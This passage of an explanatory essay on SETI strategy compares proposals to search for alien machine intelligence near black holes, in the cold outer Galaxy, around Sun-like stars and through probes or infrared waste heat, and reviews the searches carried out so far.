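where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the computing that each joule buys. Starlight warms everything in the Galaxy and thins out towards the edge, so they expected advanced societies to migrate outwards until matter became too scarce. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are also less of a danger there. They thought this migration could explain why SETI has heard nothing, since most searches look elsewhere and such compact, efficient societies would be hard to detect anyway.

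Shostak answered the outer-Galaxy idea by arguing that thermal efficiency depends only on the ratio of the heat sink's temperature to the energy source's. The best possible engine converts a fraction 1 − T_sink/T_source of its heat into useful work. Running on starlight at 6,000 kelvin, it would convert 99.94% with a sink at 3.5 kelvin and 99.96% with one at 2.7 kelvin. He concluded that a colder sink matters only if the energy source is no hotter than a few hundred degrees. He is right about engines, but Ćirković and Bradbury were counting computations per joule, which keep increasing as the machine gets colder, however hot the source is.

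A better objection is that the outskirts are barely colder. Ćirković and Bradbury give the energy density of starlight near the Sun as 7 × 10^−13 ergs per cubic centimetre, and that of the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, as 4 × 10^−13. A large black object that absorbed both would settle at about 3.5 kelvin, compared with 2.7 kelvin in intergalactic space, where only the background would warm it. Moving all the way out would therefore increase computing per joule by little more than a quarter, whereas Ćirković and Bradbury expected a considerable gain. Even 20,000 light-years closer to the centre, where their model makes starlight about seven times as strong, the object would reach only about 5 kelvin.

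A working machine's temperature depends much more on its own waste heat. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a cold machine needs an enormous radiator. The table compares three machines with one at room temperature, about 300 kelvin.

| Operating temperature | Computing per joule | Radiator area per watt | Computing per second with the same radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
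| 3,000 kelvin | 1/10 | 1/10,000 | 1,000 times |
| 300 kelvin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 kelvin | 10 times | 10,000 times | 1/1,000 |

Ćirković and Bradbury expect machines to run cold and slowly, which makes sense if energy is scarce. Machines with plenty of energy that want quick results should run hot, which favours searching near black holes and bright stars, as Shostak suggests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what machines want. Ćirković and Bradbury acknowledge that their most controversial assumption is that advanced societies try to process information as efficiently as possible.

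Bok globules are a weaker suggestion. *Looking for E.T.?* gives their temperature as about −441°F, or 10 kelvin, some 160°F colder than most of interstellar space. But these are gas temperatures, and gas in space is so thin that it hardly affects the temperature of a solid object. By Ćirković and Bradbury's figures, a dust grain near the Sun absorbs about a million times as much energy from ultraviolet light as from collisions with gas. A globule could cool a large object by blocking starlight, but only from 3.5 kelvin to 2.7 at best. Ćirković and Bradbury also had doubts about giant molecular clouds, the larger relatives of Bok globules, because massive stars form inside them and the clouds last no more than about a million years.

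### Beams between black holes

Shostak's most specific proposal is to eavesdrop on the narrow beams that machines might send each other. He suggests looking at pairs of energy-rich objects on exactly opposite sides of the sky, since a beam between them would pass near us. His examples are quasars (giant black holes feeding on gas in distant galaxies) and stellar black holes.

If the Earth is midway between the two objects and the beam is one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) wide, the objects must be opposite each other in the sky to within about an arcsecond. A random pair has about a one in 170 billion chance of lining up this well. Astronomers have confirmed only a few dozen stellar black holes, far too few to expect such a pair. But they have catalogued more than a million quasars, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). A million quasars make half a trillion pairs, about three of which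 should line up.

Quasars are so far away that the signal would spread too widely. After five billion light-years, a beam one arcsecond wide is 24,000 light-years across. From a black hole 5,000 light-years away, its width would be only about 1,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

### Accepting the machines but keeping the targets

Several researchers accepted Shostak's view of the aliens without adopting his list of places to search. John Elliott, a longtime SETI researcher, told BBC News in 2010 that Shostak was giving firmer support to a fairly common feeling in the field. He defended SETI's original focus on biology, since "you have to start somewhere", but said that after fifty years researchers were realising they were looking for an "evolutionary moving target". Both men conceded that a message from a machine might be harder to find and decode.

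The feeling was common partly because it was old. Charbonneau writes that scientists at the 1971 US–Soviet conference spent an afternoon discussing artificial intelligence. Ćirković and Bradbury report that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested at the conference that advanced computers would use the microwave background as a heat sink. Minsky also doubted that SETI could work, because an advanced society's signals would look like random noise.

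Rees made a similar point about noise at the 2015 symposium. Compression removes the predictable parts of a signal, so a better-compressed signal looks more like noise. He expected the intelligence SETI is looking for to be inorganic and to have left its makers' planet, and he thought any signal would more likely be a by-product or a malfunction than a message. Yet he recommended looking first at Earth-like planets around long-lived stars. He called this "searching under the streetlamp" because people begin where they can see. He thought few searchers would put the chance of success above 1%.

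In an article for The Conversation, Rees suggested widening the search to include industrial chemicals in the atmospheres of planets, structures built around stars to capture their light, and tiny probes in our solar system. He also thought that machines might move far from any star because thinking is easier in the cold, or hibernate for billions of years until the universe cools. This view is closer to Ćirković and Bradbury's than to Shostak's.

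Davies was equally sure that biological intelligence is "but a transitory phase", and thought it very unlikely that flesh-and-blood beings would dominate a civilisation ten million years old. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) mentions that he, too, has imagined machine minds in very cold interstellar space. But his main doubt was whether life starts often enough for anyone to exist who could build machines. He also warned that futurists extrapolate from human civilisation, which biology has shaped. So he advised astronomers to look for signs of technology in any data they already had, including geological and biological records.

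The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who summarised Shostak's Chicago talk for Smithsonian magazine, was more willing to change SETI's targets. He wrote that if Shostak is right, SETI appears to have concentrated on the wrong ones. But he noted that researchers disagree about whether computers can evolve on their own or become conscious, and that a machine's aims would be harder to work out than an animal's. Machines might also talk only to one another, so we could hear them only by accident. William Bains of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed at the same conference that this had happened with the Wow! signal. A stray beam would explain why nobody heard the signal again, but without a repeat the idea is almost impossible to test.

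### A sender that wants to be found

Benjamin Zuckerman of the University of California, Los Angeles, has made the most detailed recent case for searching Sun-like stars. He and Patrick Palmer carried out one of the first large radio searches in the early 1970s. In *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026), Zuckerman works out what a society would do if it tried as hard as it could to contact others.

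The society would first use large space telescopes to choose its targets. There are about 500,000 single Sun-like stars within about 650 light-years, and Zuckerman assumes 200,000 of them are old enough for technology to have evolved. About 60,000 of those should have a potentially habitable rocky planet. If a tenth of these planets have life, and a tenth of those with life have both land and oceans (both fractions are guesses), 600 targets remain, including the Earth. The society could then keep a separate 60-megawatt transmitter pointed at each target permanently.

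A signal beamed just widely enough to cover the Earth's orbit would be about ten billion times as strong as the faintest signal a typical SETI search can detect. Even if an ordinary radio survey averaged it over a channel 2 million hertz wide, it would appear about ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. Zuckerman therefore thinks that a search for this kind of sender doesn't need very narrow channels. Radio surveys don't normally detect old Sun-like stars, so any they did detect would immediately look suspicious.

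In a short section headed "What about AI?", Zuckerman calls AI a "wild card" and describes three possible outcomes. AI could remain a helper under biological control, it could develop alongside biology with both still mattering, or it could take over and biology would become insignificant. He thinks an interest in contacting other worlds might well survive even in the last case, if the makers had been able to give their AI consciousness and emotions such as curiosity. He doesn't say how likely each outcome is or how soon it would come, and he keeps the same target list for all three.

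That list is reasonable if the machines stayed in their home planetary systems. A curious machine would have the same reason as its makers to aim signals at planets with life, so its beam could reach Earth from wherever the machine was. But if the machine had moved to a black hole, astronomers watching Sun-like stars would miss it. A broadband survey might record the signal without anyone noticing, because gas around black holes naturally emits a lot of radio waves.

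Zuckerman also uses the lack of contact to estimate how many such societies exist. If astronomers check every old Sun-like star within 650 light-years and find nothing, the Galaxy probably has no more than about 100,000 societies trying this hard. The absence of any known alien probe near the Earth lowers his limit to about 10,000. About two million old Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light-years of us in the past two billion years, and he thinks a curious society at any of them would have sent a probe. These limits don't apply to societies that are hiding or have no interest in contact, which is how Shostak thinks the cleverest machines might behave.

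### Looking for the hardware

The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb would rather look for probes. Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he proposed a new field called SETAI, the search for extraterrestrial artificial intelligence. His premise is much the same as Shostak's, and he suggests it could explain why searches have found no signals. Societies may survive the invention of radio but quickly stop producing the signals we look for.

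He also speculates that machines might communicate through gravitational waves or dark matter. Portal Vigília points out that there is no evidence such technology is possible. These ideas also would not give astronomers anything definite to search for.

In an essay for The Debrief, Loeb argues that once a society can leave its natural habitat, its hardware could be anywhere, so it makes sense to start searching near "the nearest lamppost, our Sun". His Galileo Project looks for technological objects inside the Earth's orbit. It runs an observatory at Harvard, is building two more in Pennsylvania and Nevada, and plans to use data from the Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile.

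Rees and Loeb both favor looking where searching is easiest, which for Rees meant Earth-like planets and for Loeb means the solar system. Loeb's approach could find a probe that transmits nothing, but only if the probe has come here. A machine that has all it needs beside a distant black hole would have no obvious reason to send one.

### What the searches have covered

Astronomers have since searched the centre of our own Galaxy, which is on Shostak's list. Rees mentioned it in 2015 as a target of Breakthrough Listen, and Vishal Gajjar and colleagues published the programme's first results from there in 2021. They found no signal in about 18 hours of observations with the Green Bank and Parkes telescopes. Because the Galactic Centre is some 26,000 light-years away, even the most sensitive observations could only have detected a transmitter with an effective power of at least 5 × 10^17 watts,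 about 25,000 times that of the radar beam from the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico.

Gajjar and colleagues surveyed one of the places where Shostak most favours looking for machines, but their main reason was the traditional one. They chose the direction because it contains more potentially habitable systems than any other line of sight.

Breakthrough Listen came closer to Shostak's request with its "Exotica" catalogue, a list of 700 unusual targets (Mind Matters, 2020). It wanted an example of every known kind of astronomical object, so it included black holes, neutron stars and quasars. But a few examples of each kind can't test whether machines prefer one of them.

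Searches for waste heat are better suited to finding machines that don't send signals, because any machine that uses energy gives off heat. Shostak recommends looking for stars and galaxies that are unusually bright in the infrared, and for nebulae with too little deuterium, a possible fusion fuel. The infrared idea comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that a society might surround its star with structures to capture the light. He called the result an "artificial biosphere", so he was thinking of a home for living things.

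By the time Nielsen discussed the field in *SETI's Charismatic Megafauna* (2019), it included a dedicated project at Penn State, Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies. Jason Wright and his team used an infrared space telescope to examine about 100,000 galaxies. In 2015 they reported that none had a civilisation turning more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight into heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for a figure above 50%, but dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow. In 2024 another team, Project Hephaistos, picked seven candidates from about five million stars in our Galaxy. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, probably dusty galaxies in the background.

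These results are evidence against machines that spread through a whole galaxy and capture nearly all its starlight. They provide little evidence about the small, efficient societies Ćirković and Bradbury imagine, or about a machine powered by a black hole.

Shostak's argument has changed how astronomers talk about aliens more than where they look for them, and most of the search is still traditional. Astronomy magazine calls radio the "go-to method" and describes today's experiments as similar to Drake's. The SETI Institute's current survey, which Shostak works on, still uses habitability to choose targets.

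### The case for habitable planets

Shostak has never asked his colleagues to stop studying habitable planets, though he has sometimes seemed close to it. In a 2010 paper quoted in *Alien Life*, he wrote that hunting for biological versions of ourselves may have a "less than promising prospect". But in 2016, according to *Electronic E.T.*, he told an audience in San Francisco that he wasn't advising anyone to stop studying worlds such as Proxima b, a planet 4.2 light-years away. Simple life could remain on such a planet long after its most intelligent inhabitants had become machines and left.

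Distance is another good reason to keep looking at planets. The nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light-years away, so a transmitter there would have to be nearly 140,000 times as powerful as one at Proxima b to appear equally bright. Machines with abundant energy might transmit at that power, but only if they wanted to.

Astronomers can also avoid choosing where to look by scanning as much of the sky as possible, which Shostak calls the simplest way to adapt the search. But the telescope then spends less time on each direction, so it misses fainter signals from nearby planets that a targeted search would have detected.
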